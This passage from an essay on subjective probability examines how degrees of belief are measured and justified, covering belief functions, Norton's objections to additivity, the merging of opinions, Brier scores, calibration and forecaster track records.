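Ramsey's method has the same advantage, because it fixes the number for each event almost independently of the rest, requiring only that the numbers for an event and its opposite add up to 1. But the philosopher Lyle Zynda raised a problem for it in 2000. Someone whose choices maximise expected utility can also be described as having different degrees of belief and following a different rule. Zynda replaced each probability p with 9p + 1 and adjusted the rule so that it gave the same choices. He suggested that only what the two descriptions share is real, and that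 this may be no more than her ranking of events from less to more likely.

Elliott replies that the degrees of belief, the values and the rule form a package. In the race, with credences of 0.40 in A and 0.25 in C, the $2 ticket on C was worth more than the $1 ticket on A. If we square the credences but leave the rule alone, we get 16 cents for the A ticket and 12.5 for the C ticket, and so predict the wrong choice. If we also change the rule, so that it takes the square root of each number before multiplying by the prize, we predict the right one. Similarly, we could measure acceleration in schmetres per second squared, but we would then have to rewrite the law that force equals mass times acceleration, using an odd-looking formula that describes the same forces.

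This seems to answer Zynda. If his argument worked, it would cast doubt even on the order of her beliefs, since we can scramble that order too and still devise a rule that predicts her choices.

Another objection is that a Zen monk who has beliefs but no preferences makes no choices that reveal his beliefs. Elliott follows Ramsey in treating the degree of a belief as a causal property, so the strength of the monk's beliefs is how strongly they would typically guide his choices if he cared about anything. Critics also complain that Ramsey's theorem shows only that a person acts as if she had certain beliefs and desires. Elliott agrees, but says that the theorem assumes a theory of how people choose and is meant to explain what the numbers in that theory mean, not to prove that she has those beliefs and desires.

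That reply makes the measurement only as good as the theory. If people distort probabilities when they choose, Ramsey's formula will give the distorted weights instead of their credences. Elliott notes that further assumptions about preferences can separate the credences from the distortion, but the credences then depend on those assumptions. The woman who matches red from the unknown urn to 42 sectors when she bets, but says it is as likely as half the wheel, will get different numbers under different theories of choice, while an epistemic account can accept what she says.

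Elliott prefers the decision-theoretic family but doesn't think only one can be right, since physicists can also explain the measurement of mass in several ways. For someone whose judgements are additive and who maximises expected utility, both families give the same number.

### Wheels and witnesses

Both families allow numbers that aren't additive, but their standard versions are meant to produce probabilities. In *Weighing Evidence*, Shafer and Tversky (1983) treat additivity as depending on the standard chosen. They compare a theory of probability to a language. Its vocabulary is a scale of degrees, and each degree gets its meaning from a canonical example, a simple case where everyone agrees that this degree of belief is appropriate. Its grammar is a set of rules for combining judgements. To use the theory, a person looks for the canonical example that most resembles her evidence.

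The canonical examples for ordinary probabilities are games of chance. In this language, a person who gives rain a probability of 0.3 judges that her evidence supports rain about as strongly as if she knew that a chance device would produce rain with a probability of 30 per cent. She doesn't have to think that the weather works that way. Shafer and Tversky, like Suppes, think that she constructs her number when she makes the comparison. They also think that thinking about frequencies and causes helps her more than thinking about bets, which divert her attention to money and to what her opponent may know.

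Glenn Shafer had developed another theory, the theory of belief functions, in 1976. Its canonical examples are messages whose meaning depends on chance. In one, a machine has a known chance of being in a mode where it broadcasts only truths. In its other mode, nobody can predict what it will do. In a more general example, someone encodes a message with a code chosen at random from a known list. We decode the message with every code on the list, and our degree of belief in A is the total chance of the codes under which the message implies A.

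An unreliable witness resembles the machine. Suppose a clerk says that the council will approve the bridge, and there is a 0.7 chance that she is reliable. If she is reliable, the council will approve it. If she isn't, her statement is no evidence either way, and the council may still approve it. The degree of belief in approval is therefore 0.7. The degree of belief in the opposite is 0, because nothing supports it, so the two add up to only 0.7.

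The degrees of belief that the council will approve and that it won't can both be above zero if witnesses disagree. For example, a clerk with a 0.8 chance of being reliable might say that the council will approve, while a journalist with a 0.5 chance says that it won't. We assume that the two witnesses' reliabilities are independent.

| Clerk | Journalist | Chance beforehand | Chance given that they disagree | What follows |
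|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Reliable | 0.4 | 0 | Impossible |
| Reliable | Unreliable | 0.4 | 2/3 | Approval |
| Unreliable | Reliable | 0.1 | 1/6 | No approval |
| Unreliable | Unreliable | 0.1 | 1/6 | Nothing |

They can't both be reliable, so we drop the top row and divide the other chances by their total, 0.6. The degrees of belief are then 2/3 in approval and 1/6 in its opposite. These add up to 5/6, and the remaining 1/6 is assigned to neither.

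Someone using ordinary probabilities would have to divide up that remainder. For the clerk alone, she would need a credence in approval before hearing the clerk, and a view about what an unreliable clerk would say. If she began at 0.5 and thought an unreliable clerk was as likely to say one thing as the other, her credence in approval would rise to 0.85. Shafer and Tversky think neither language is always better, and they recommend evaluating each by how well a person can make the judgments it requires for a given problem.

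Belief functions differ from probabilities more deeply than squares or odds do. After hearing only the clerk with a 0.7 chance of being reliable, the degree of belief in "no approval" is 0, the same as for the impossible event. Any renumbering that kept the order would keep the two equal, so on an additive scale "no approval" would have probability 0 and approval would have probability 1. But the clerk's word doesn't make approval certain. The choice between measuring support against wheels and measuring it against witnesses is therefore a real one. Measuring against witnesses still requires an additive scale, though, because the chances of the cases in the table have to add up to 1.

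### Norton's objection

The philosopher of science Norton, in *Why Not Bayes*, argues that no proof can establish that degrees of belief must be additive. Such a proof is a deduction, and its conclusion isn't a truth of logic, so its premises must be at least as strong as the conclusion. Assuming additivity outright therefore carries no more risk of error than assuming those premises.

Norton looks for the hidden assumption in several proofs. Richard Cox and Edwin Jaynes derived the probability rules from conditions that they thought any reasonable degrees of belief would meet. One condition is that the degree of belief in an event determines the degree of belief in its opposite. Belief functions don't meet this condition. When the clerk says that the council will approve, the degree for approval rises from 0 to 0.7, but the degree for "no approval" stays at 0.

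According to the Dutch book argument, a person whose prices for bets don't add up is exposed to a guaranteed loss. The argument assumes that she has a fair price for every bet, and Norton argues that this amounts to assuming additivity. Suppose that 14 of 100 people listed in a telephone directory were born on a Monday, and that a ticket for each of the 100 pays $1 if that person was. Buyer and seller both break even at 14 cents a ticket, and any other price favours one of them. Fair prices are therefore frequencies, so they add in the way frequencies do.

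This part of the case is less convincing because it takes a fair price to be one at which both sides would do equally well in the long run. De Finetti meant a price at which the person is willing to take either side, and she can be willing to do so at prices that don't add up as probabilities must. The Dutch book argument is addressed to such a person. Still, as Norton also says, it is a strong assumption that she has a single price for every bet, since a cautious person may buy a bet only at a low price and sell it only at a high one.

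The general argument is correct about logic, but it would count equally against every valid argument for a conclusion that logic alone doesn't settle. People often accept several conditions without noticing what those conditions jointly imply. The woman who matched "approves or rejects" to 75 sectors instead of 80 might accept qualitative additivity and revise her answer once someone took her through the steps. Norton calls this gain merely psychological, but it is still a gain for her. Norton is right, though, that the proofs have no force for someone who rejects qualitative additivity.

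Norton also describes a state of mind that seems to have no place on an additive scale. Suppose we know only that a goblet holds wine and water, with a ratio of wine to water between 1/2 and 2. If we divide that range into three equal parts and treat them alike, the part from 1/2 to 1 has probability 1/3, so there is a 1/3 chance of more water than wine. But the ratio of water to wine also lies between 1/2 and 2, so the same reasoning gives a 1/3 chance of more wine than water. The two chances add up to 2/3, when they should add up to 1, leaving aside an exact tie.

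Puzzles like this one usually count against the principle of indifference. Norton keeps the principle and gives up additivity. If we are completely ignorant, we have no more reason to believe an event than its opposite, so the two have equal support. Call the three parts of the range A, B and C. An event never has more support than another that it implies, so

A ≤ "A or B" = C ≤ "B or C" = A

The chain of comparisons ends where it began, so everything in it has equal support. Norton extends this argument to conclude that all events that are neither certain nor impossible have the same support. Replacing probabilities with their squares or odds can't produce this ordering, because it violates qualitative additivity, which requires that if A and B are mutually exclusive and "A or B" is no more likely than A, then B is no more likely than the impossible event.

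Someone who took one-dollar, even-money bets on all three parts would win one dollar and lose two, whichever part was true, so a bookmaker could exploit her. Norton answers that she should refuse the bets and keep her beliefs.

Bayesians, who hold that degrees of belief should follow the probability rules, have several replies. One is to use only the finest division of the possibilities, but neither way of dividing the goblet's contents is finer. Another is the subjectivist's answer to the urn of coloured balls, that nobody has to spread their belief evenly over the possibilities in both divisions. This is a good answer for someone with an opinion about the goblet, but Norton's example is meant for someone without one.

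Bayesians can represent the belief of someone completely ignorant of the proportions of wine and water with an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities instead of a single number. For the proposition that there is more wine than water, the range would be 0 to 1. Norton accepts a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1 as a good description of complete ignorance, but he objects to using sets of additive probabilities to imitate something that isn't additive. Another defect of these sets is that evidence may never narrow the range, a problem called inertia.

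Even so, any set of probabilities used as an imprecise credence makes "A or B" at least as likely as A, and many such sets make it more likely. Norton's rule gives the two exactly equal support, so a ticket that wins on A would be no better if it also won on B. It is hard to believe that someone who thought B possible would turn down the extra chance if it were free. Norton could reply that the rule concerns how far evidence supports a claim, not what anyone should pay for a ticket, but then it is less clear that the rule describes a person's degrees of belief.

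An interviewer could tell the two descriptions apart by adding sectors, as in the test for a tie. Someone who thought the mixture exactly as likely as not to contain more wine than water would match that event to 50 sectors out of 100 and consider 70 sectors clearly more likely. Someone completely ignorant would have no opinion at either number.

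## Whether the beliefs behind the numbers are arbitrary

Suppose the woman who matched approval of the bridge to 36 sectors out of 100 has a neighbour who matches it to 90. Both chose carefully and have no special feelings about betting on the council, and both sets of matches obey the axioms. Both measurements may be accurate, but that is no reason to think that 0.36 or 0.90 is a sensible opinion about the bridge.

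The American philosopher Henry Kyburg raised this kind of objection against de Finetti and Savage in a 1978 survey of the subjective theory. He argued that the theory is false if read as a description of people, because their degrees of belief often break the axioms, and nearly empty if read as advice, because the axioms allow any credence between 0 and 1 in the bridge as long as the person's other credences fit. He was also unpersuaded by the threat of a Dutch book, because anyone who can add will turn down a set of tickets that is certain to lose money, whatever she believes about each ticket.

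Kyburg also complained that a coherent person can be very sure of things she has never observed, even when her opinions look like those of someone who knows little. For example, a woman is about to draw balls from an urn, replacing each one, and she doesn't think the order of the results matters. Her credence is 0.01 that the first ball will be purple, and 0.02 that the second will be purple if the first is. Her credence that both will be purple is therefore 0.0002, so her belief about the long-run share of purple has a variance of 0.0002 − 0.01², or 0.0001, and a standard deviation of 0.01. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of a result ten or more standard deviations from the average is at most 1 in 100. Before she has seen any balls, she must therefore be at least 99 per cent sure that purple balls will make up less than 11 per cent of a long series of draws.

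A subjectivist can answer that she should change one of her two numbers if she finds this consequence too bold. If she raised the 0.02 to 0.5, the same calculation would require her to be only 51 per cent sure. But the axioms don't require her to raise it.

*Understanding Subjective Probabilities*, an introduction for sceptics, gives a blunter, everyday version of the charge. Alice says that something is 20 per cent likely, and Bob replies, "You just made that number up!" The introduction answers that a rough guess can still be informative. Someone who can't tell whether a room is at 21 or 23 degrees may be very sure that it isn't at 15. This is fair, but a thermometer will show whose guess about the room was best, and the subjectivist needs some other way to tell good guesses about the bridge from bad ones.

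### What coherence rules out

A credence is tied to many others, so a person can't change it alone. Suppose the woman gives approval a probability of 0.6 if the mayor backs the bridge and 0.2 if he doesn't, and her credence that he will back it is 0.4. Her credence in approval must then be

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36

If she would rather say 0.50, she also has to change something else, for example by raising her credence in the mayor's support to 0.75. Her neighbour can't get to 0.90 just by being more confident of the mayor's support, because even certainty would only bring the figure to 0.6. He must also disagree with her about how councillors vote when the mayor backs a project, and the two of them can look into that together.

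In *Role and Meaning of Subjective Probability*, the physicist D'Agostini (2000) relies on connections like these when he denies that "subjective" means "arbitrary". His example has six boxes that look the same from outside. Each holds five balls, with no white balls in the first, one in the second, and so on up to five. Someone picks a box at random, draws a white ball and puts it back. The probability of white was 50 per cent for the first draw and is 73 per cent for a second draw from the same box, because a white ball is more likely to have come from a box with many white balls. Anyone who accepts the set-up has to accept both figures.

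The 73 per cent is only a degree of belief, because if someone kept drawing from the chosen box, white would come up about 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the time. In D'Agostini's example, everybody agrees on the 73 per cent because they all start by considering the six boxes equally likely. But someone who was nearly certain at the start that the box held one white ball would stay close to 20 per cent after the draw, and would be just as coherent.

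Coherence also permits opinions that almost everyone would call absurd. A gambler might treat coin tosses as draws without replacement from a bag of 50 heads and 50 tails. After ten heads in a row, his credence in another head is 40/90, or about 0.44, because he thinks the heads are running out. His beliefs about the first hundred tosses obey every axiom, and no bookmaker can construct a set of bets on which he is sure to lose money.

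D'Agostini would object that the gambler has ignored what he knows about coins, since a responsible person takes everything relevant into account, including that other people give different odds. Dawid (2018), in *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*, likewise insists that "subjective" doesn't mean "anything goes", and that a person's probabilities should make full use of what she knows. He quotes de Finetti's view that every probability evaluation has an objective component, the known facts, and a subjective one, the person's opinion about unknown facts given the known ones. This describes de Finetti's practice well, but the axioms don't require people to use all their knowledge sensibly. Kyburg complained that the axioms do too little, and a subjectivist who adds this requirement partly agrees with him.

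### How far shared evidence brings people together

Subjectivists often reply that the starting opinion soon stops mattering. Suppose two people wonder how often a new bus service will be on time. A Beta distribution, which has two numbers, a and b, is a common way to describe their opinions. Someone with the belief Beta(a, b) gives the next bus a probability of a/(a + b) of being on time. Each on-time bus she sees adds 1 to a, and each late one adds 1 to b.

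One person starts with Beta(1, 1), under which every long-run share of punctual buses is equally likely. The other starts with Beta(8, 2), as though he had already counted eight punctual buses and two late ones. The table shows how likely each thinks the next bus is to be on time if 60 per cent of the buses they see are on time.

| Buses seen | On time | Started at Beta(1, 1) | Started at Beta(8, 2) | Gap |
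|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.583 | 0.700 | 0.117 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.598 | 0.618 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.600 | 0.602 | 0.002 |

After a hundred buses they nearly agree. How quickly people come to agree depends on how firmly they held their first opinions. Someone who started with Beta(800, 200) would also have expected 80 per cent of buses to be on time, but after the same hundred buses would still expect 78 per cent. However much evidence there is, a person can coherently start with a belief so firm that the evidence barely changes it.

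Zaffora Blando, in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, describes how subjectivists have used mathematical results of this kind to answer the charge of subjectivity. Suppes wrote in 1966 that a well-designed experiment will swamp differences in prior opinion. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Savage suggested in 1963 that the merging of opinions is one reason why people call empirical research objective. The best-known general result is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. For a woman and her neighbour, it requires that:

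- Both of them see the same evidence and update on it by the usual rule, so that the new credence in an event is the old credence in the event given the evidence.
- The evidence keeps growing, and in the limit it would settle every question on which they have an opinion.
- Every event to which he gives a probability of 0 also has a probability of 0 for her.

She must then give probability 1 to their opinions becoming as close as one likes. For him to expect the same, she must also give probability 0 only to events to which he gives 0.

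The last requirement, absolute continuity, is the demanding one. Suppose he is certain that a coin is fair, while she starts with Beta(1, 1). He gives probability 1 to heads making up exactly half of an endless series of tosses, and she gives this probability 0. If the long-run share of heads is 60 per cent, her probability of heads on the next toss will approach 0.6, while his will stay at 0.5. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, argue that rationality doesn't require absolute continuity, since it is hard to say whose opinions a person's own would have to be continuous with. Miller and Sanchirico object that writers present such assumptions as if they excluded only the occasional perverse case.

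Even when the requirements hold, the conclusion is about what the person expects. Clark Glymour said that a related theorem, on convergence to the truth, shows only that Bayesians are certain they will reach the truth, not that they will. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Belot considers this a defect of Bayesianism because it makes a kind of arrogance compulsory. Elga replied in *Bayesian Humility* (2016) that Bayesians can avoid the arrogance if they don't extend additivity to infinite series of events. That seems right, but the theorems meant to answer the charge of subjectivity usually rely on this extension.

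With a finite amount of evidence, coherent people's degrees of belief can even move apart. Nielsen and Stewart imagine two polling experts and an election with two candidates from each of two parties. The table gives each candidate's probability of winning, in twelfths.

| | First party, Ames | First party, Bell | Second party, Cole | Second party, Dunn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
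| Second expert | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The first expert's credence that the first party will win is 5/12, and the second expert's is 7/12. Both then learn that Ames has won the first party's primary and Cole has won the second's. The first expert thinks Cole is twice as likely to win as Ames, so his credence in the first party falls to 1/3. The second thinks Ames is twice as likely to win as Cole, so hers rises to 2/3. Neither has made a mistake. Their credences moved in opposite directions because he thinks Ames is the weaker of the first party's two candidates, while she thinks Ames is much stronger than the other.

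In another of their examples, two people each have credence 0.5 in the event that a coin shows heads and a certain claim is true, or shows tails and the claim is false. Both consider the coin fair. After they see one toss, their credences in the event are 0.1 and 0.9. They disagreed about the claim all along, and once they know how the coin landed, the event depends only on whether the claim is true.

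There is little evidence about how the council will vote on the bridge. The woman and her neighbour may read the same newspaper reports and hear the same speeches before the vote, but no theorem guarantees that a few reports will bring their probabilities of 0.36 and 0.90 together. The vote will end their disagreement, but by then nobody will need a forecast.

They could treat the vote as one of a series, such as all the council's votes on large projects. De Finetti explained when a person may learn from such a series. If the order of the results makes no difference to her, her credences behave as if the events had a fixed but unknown chance, and with enough results her credence in the next success will almost certainly approach the observed share of successes. He called such events exchangeable. Chew and Sagi use the word differently, for their test of swapping prizes. De Finetti's result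 explains why a subjectivist should care about frequencies, but someone first has to judge that the events are exchangeable in his sense.

Dawid shows how much a probability can depend on which past cases we use. Suppose many students take many examinations, and we want the probability that Thomas will fail Statistics. We could use his failure rate on other papers (say 10 per cent), other students' failure rate in Statistics (30 per cent) or the overall failure rate (20 per cent). We could also add the first two and subtract the third, which gives 20 per cent. If Thomas has taken Statistics twice before and failed both times, his record in the subject gives 100 per cent. These frequencies support probabilities from 0.1 to 1. Disputes over which group of past cases to use are common enough to have a nickname, "reference class tennis".

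### Rules for choosing the starting belief

Objective Bayesians want to settle more of this by rule. The University of Kent's *Objective Bayesianism* sets out the version associated with the philosopher Jon Williamson, which has three requirements. A person's credences should obey the probability axioms. They should also fit what the evidence establishes about chances. For example, if she knows only that a chance lies between two values, her credence should not fall outside them. Otherwise, her credences should be as even as possible, coming close to 0 or 1 only when the other requirements require it.

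The rules give definite answers in the bridge case. If the woman knows only that the council will approve, reject or postpone, her credence in each should be 1/3. If she learns that the chance of approval is between 0.5 and 0.7, she should raise her credence in approval to 0.5, which keeps the three credences as even as possible, and give 0.25 each to rejection and postponement. If she learns instead that the chance is between 0.2 and 0.5, she should stay at 1/3.

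This is the most direct answer to Kyburg, who also wanted probabilities to come from known frequencies, though he allowed them to be ranges. Two people with the same evidence and the same list of outcomes will reach the same numbers. The neighbour may say 0.90 only if he can cite evidence for it, and the gambler who thinks heads are running out has no justification for that belief.

The trouble comes mostly from the demand for evenness. Like the principle of indifference, it gives answers that depend on how one lists the outcomes. In its simplest form it also stops people from learning. If all 1,024 sequences of ten tosses are equally likely, nine heads in a row leave the probability of a tenth at 1/2. Williamson's requirement about chances is meant to deal with this, because nine heads are evidence that the coin favours heads. But one must then decide how strongly nine tosses restrict the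 chance, which is much the same as deciding how slowly a Beta distribution should change with new evidence. Masterton (2015), in *Equivocation for the Objective Bayesian*, accepts the general approach but argues that Williamson's definition of evenness puts objectionable constraints on credences, and proposes another. He also points out that some subjectivists already fit their credences to evidence about chances, so the demand for evenness is what separates them from objective Bayesians.

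Edwin Jaynes called prior probabilities "basically arbitrary and undefined" if they represent mere opinions, and he wanted any two people with the same information to assign the same probabilities. D'Agostini, defending the subjectivist side, considers this naive because no two people ever have the same information. He asks when a person is supposed to have been completely ignorant, at conception or at birth. He accepts that standard priors are useful in some applications, but thinks that people who apply them mechanically throw away real knowledge for mathematical convenience.

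This is a good reason not to treat the woman as ignorant about councils when she has lived under one for thirty years, but it doesn't answer Jaynes's question about two people whose information really is the same. In that case, a strict subjectivist has to say that both 0.36 and 0.90 are permissible. She can still call the neighbour foolish, but she means that his number clashes with her own opinions about how councils behave, and he can say the same of hers.

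### Scoring forecasts

Once the council has voted, we can compare the credences with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the council approves the bridge, the woman scores (1 − 0.36)², or 0.41, and her neighbour scores 0.01. If it doesn't, she scores 0.13 and he scores 0.81. The Brier score is the quadratic scoring rule with the direction reversed, so an honest report still gives the best expected score.

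We learn little from one score, because a sensible forecast can turn out badly. With many forecasts, we can also check calibration. Suppose a woman forecasts the chance of rain on each of 200 days, using only three different probabilities.

| Forecast | Days | Days with rain | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 |

She is well calibrated at 0.1 and 0.5 but overconfident at 0.9. Her average Brier score is 0.146, and it would have been 0.143 if she had said 0.8 on the last 60 days.

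Calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful. It rained on 39 per cent of the days, so someone who said 0.39 every morning would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. Their average score would have been 0.238. Someone who always said 0.5 would have scored 0.25 every day, whether or not it rained. Any other forecast scores worse than 0.25 either when it rains or when it doesn't, and objective Bayesians use this kind of worst-case reasoning to defend even credences. The reasoning appeals less to someone who already has evidence about the day's weather.

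The subjectivist can use scores to compare forecasters who are all coherent. The gambler who thinks heads are running out may be as coherent as his friends, but he will score worse than they do over enough tosses. De Finetti held that no fact can prove or disprove a belief, but he was willing to let such comparisons influence his later judgements. A run of bad scores would be a good reason to trust one's own judgement less, though it wouldn't show that any particular forecast was unreasonable when it was made.

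### What rounding costs

Scores also help answer the complaint that the numbers are falsely precise. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) quote an intelligence textbook by Mark Lowenthal, who asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance apart from greater conviction. They also describe how vague wording misled President Kennedy before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30 per cent, but told him in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

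If the detail in people's numbers is meaningless, rounding the numbers should not make them less accurate. Friedman and colleagues tested this with data from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. They divided the scale from 0 to 1 into a few categories, moved each forecast to the middle of its category and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. Two categories correspond to phrases like "we judge", three to low, medium and high confidence, and seven to a list of phrases from "remote" to "almost certain".

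| Forecasters | Average Brier score | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 1.9% worse | 11.8% worse | 31.4% worse |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% worse | 5.9% worse | 15.0% worse |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 3.3% worse | 17.8% worse | 48.6% worse |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% worse | 236.1% worse | 562.0% worse |

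The superforecasters were the best 2 per cent of forecasters in each year. Their percentage losses are large partly because their original scores were so low. A forecast of 0.98 for an event that happens scores 0.0004, and rounding it to 0.75 raises the score to 0.0625, more than 150 times as much. Their median losses were smaller, at 10 per cent with seven categories and 142 per cent with two.

Rounding therefore lost information, even for untrained people working alone. Easy questions about the next few days didn't account for the losses. Education and skill with numbers made no clear difference to how finely a person could usefully divide the scale, but an hour's training in probability did.

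However, Friedman and colleagues could detect a loss of accuracy for the average superforecaster only when they rounded forecasts into fewer than about 11 categories, each roughly nine percentage points wide. Using seven categories reduced accuracy very little for the whole group of forecasters. Three quarters of all the forecasts were multiples of 0.05. The study therefore offers a good answer to Lowenthal about 0.6 and 0.7, at least for skilled forecasters, but it gives no reason to think that the difference between 0.36 and 0.37 is meaningful.

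The participants were volunteers who made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. They forecast in numbers, so Friedman and colleagues had to simulate vague language by rounding. That may understate the harm of vagueness, since a reader can also misunderstand a phrase, as Kennedy did.

### What a track record shows about a new kind of question

Good scores can come from luck. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that in a tournament of 50 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities contain a good deal of random error beats a perfect forecaster 24 per cent of the time. More questions reduce the role of luck. Luck can't fully explain the results of the Good Judgment Project, because superforecasters generally continued to outperform others in later years, on new questions.

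Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. According to *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, professional forecasters on the website Metaculus beat a constant forecast of 0.5 by about 0.13 points, whereas prediction markets on sport beat it by only 0.04. Their scores were therefore about 0.12 and 0.21 respectively. People who bet on sport are not necessarily poor forecasters, since games between evenly matched teams may be hard to predict.

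A score from 2026 is even harder to interpret. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, gives superforecasters a Brier score of about 0.039 on questions taken from prediction markets, against 0.059 for the best AI system. The superforecasters' score is less than half the 0.093 they had in the earlier tournaments. But forecasters on this benchmark could see the market's price, and anyone could have done well by copying it. *The Copier Line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. The Forecasting Research Institute has since concluded, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that the best AI systems have probably caught up with superforecasters. The human scores come from a single exercise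 in 2024, and Good Judgment points out in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the AI systems now answer different questions from the ones the humans answered.

Suppose a woman has answered 500 questions about elections, treaties and prices over the next few months, and the events to which she gave 0.3 happened 30 per cent of the time. She now gives 0.3 to the claim that a new technology will put most of the country's lorry drivers out of work within thirty years. Her record is a reason to listen to her, because it shows that she is careful, knows how much she doesn't know, and uses numbers consistently. But how much it counts here depends on how similar one thinks the new question is to the old ones, which is the same sort of judgement as choosing a failure rate for Thomas. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention the view that every event is unique in some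 way, and that what counts as unique depends on the reference class. On that view the question about lorry drivers is no different in principle from one about an election, but her forecasts have been tested on many elections and never on anything thirty years away.

Another forecaster with an equally good record might say 0.7. Calibration doesn't favour either forecast, since two people can both be well calibrated over hundreds of questions and still disagree about the next one. After thirty years, each would have only one score on this question, 0.09 for one and 0.49 for the other. They would learn more by splitting the question into steps, as one can with a rare event. Some steps, such as whether a regulator will approve driverless lorries by next summer, are close to questions they have answered before, so their records are a good guide to their accuracy on those.
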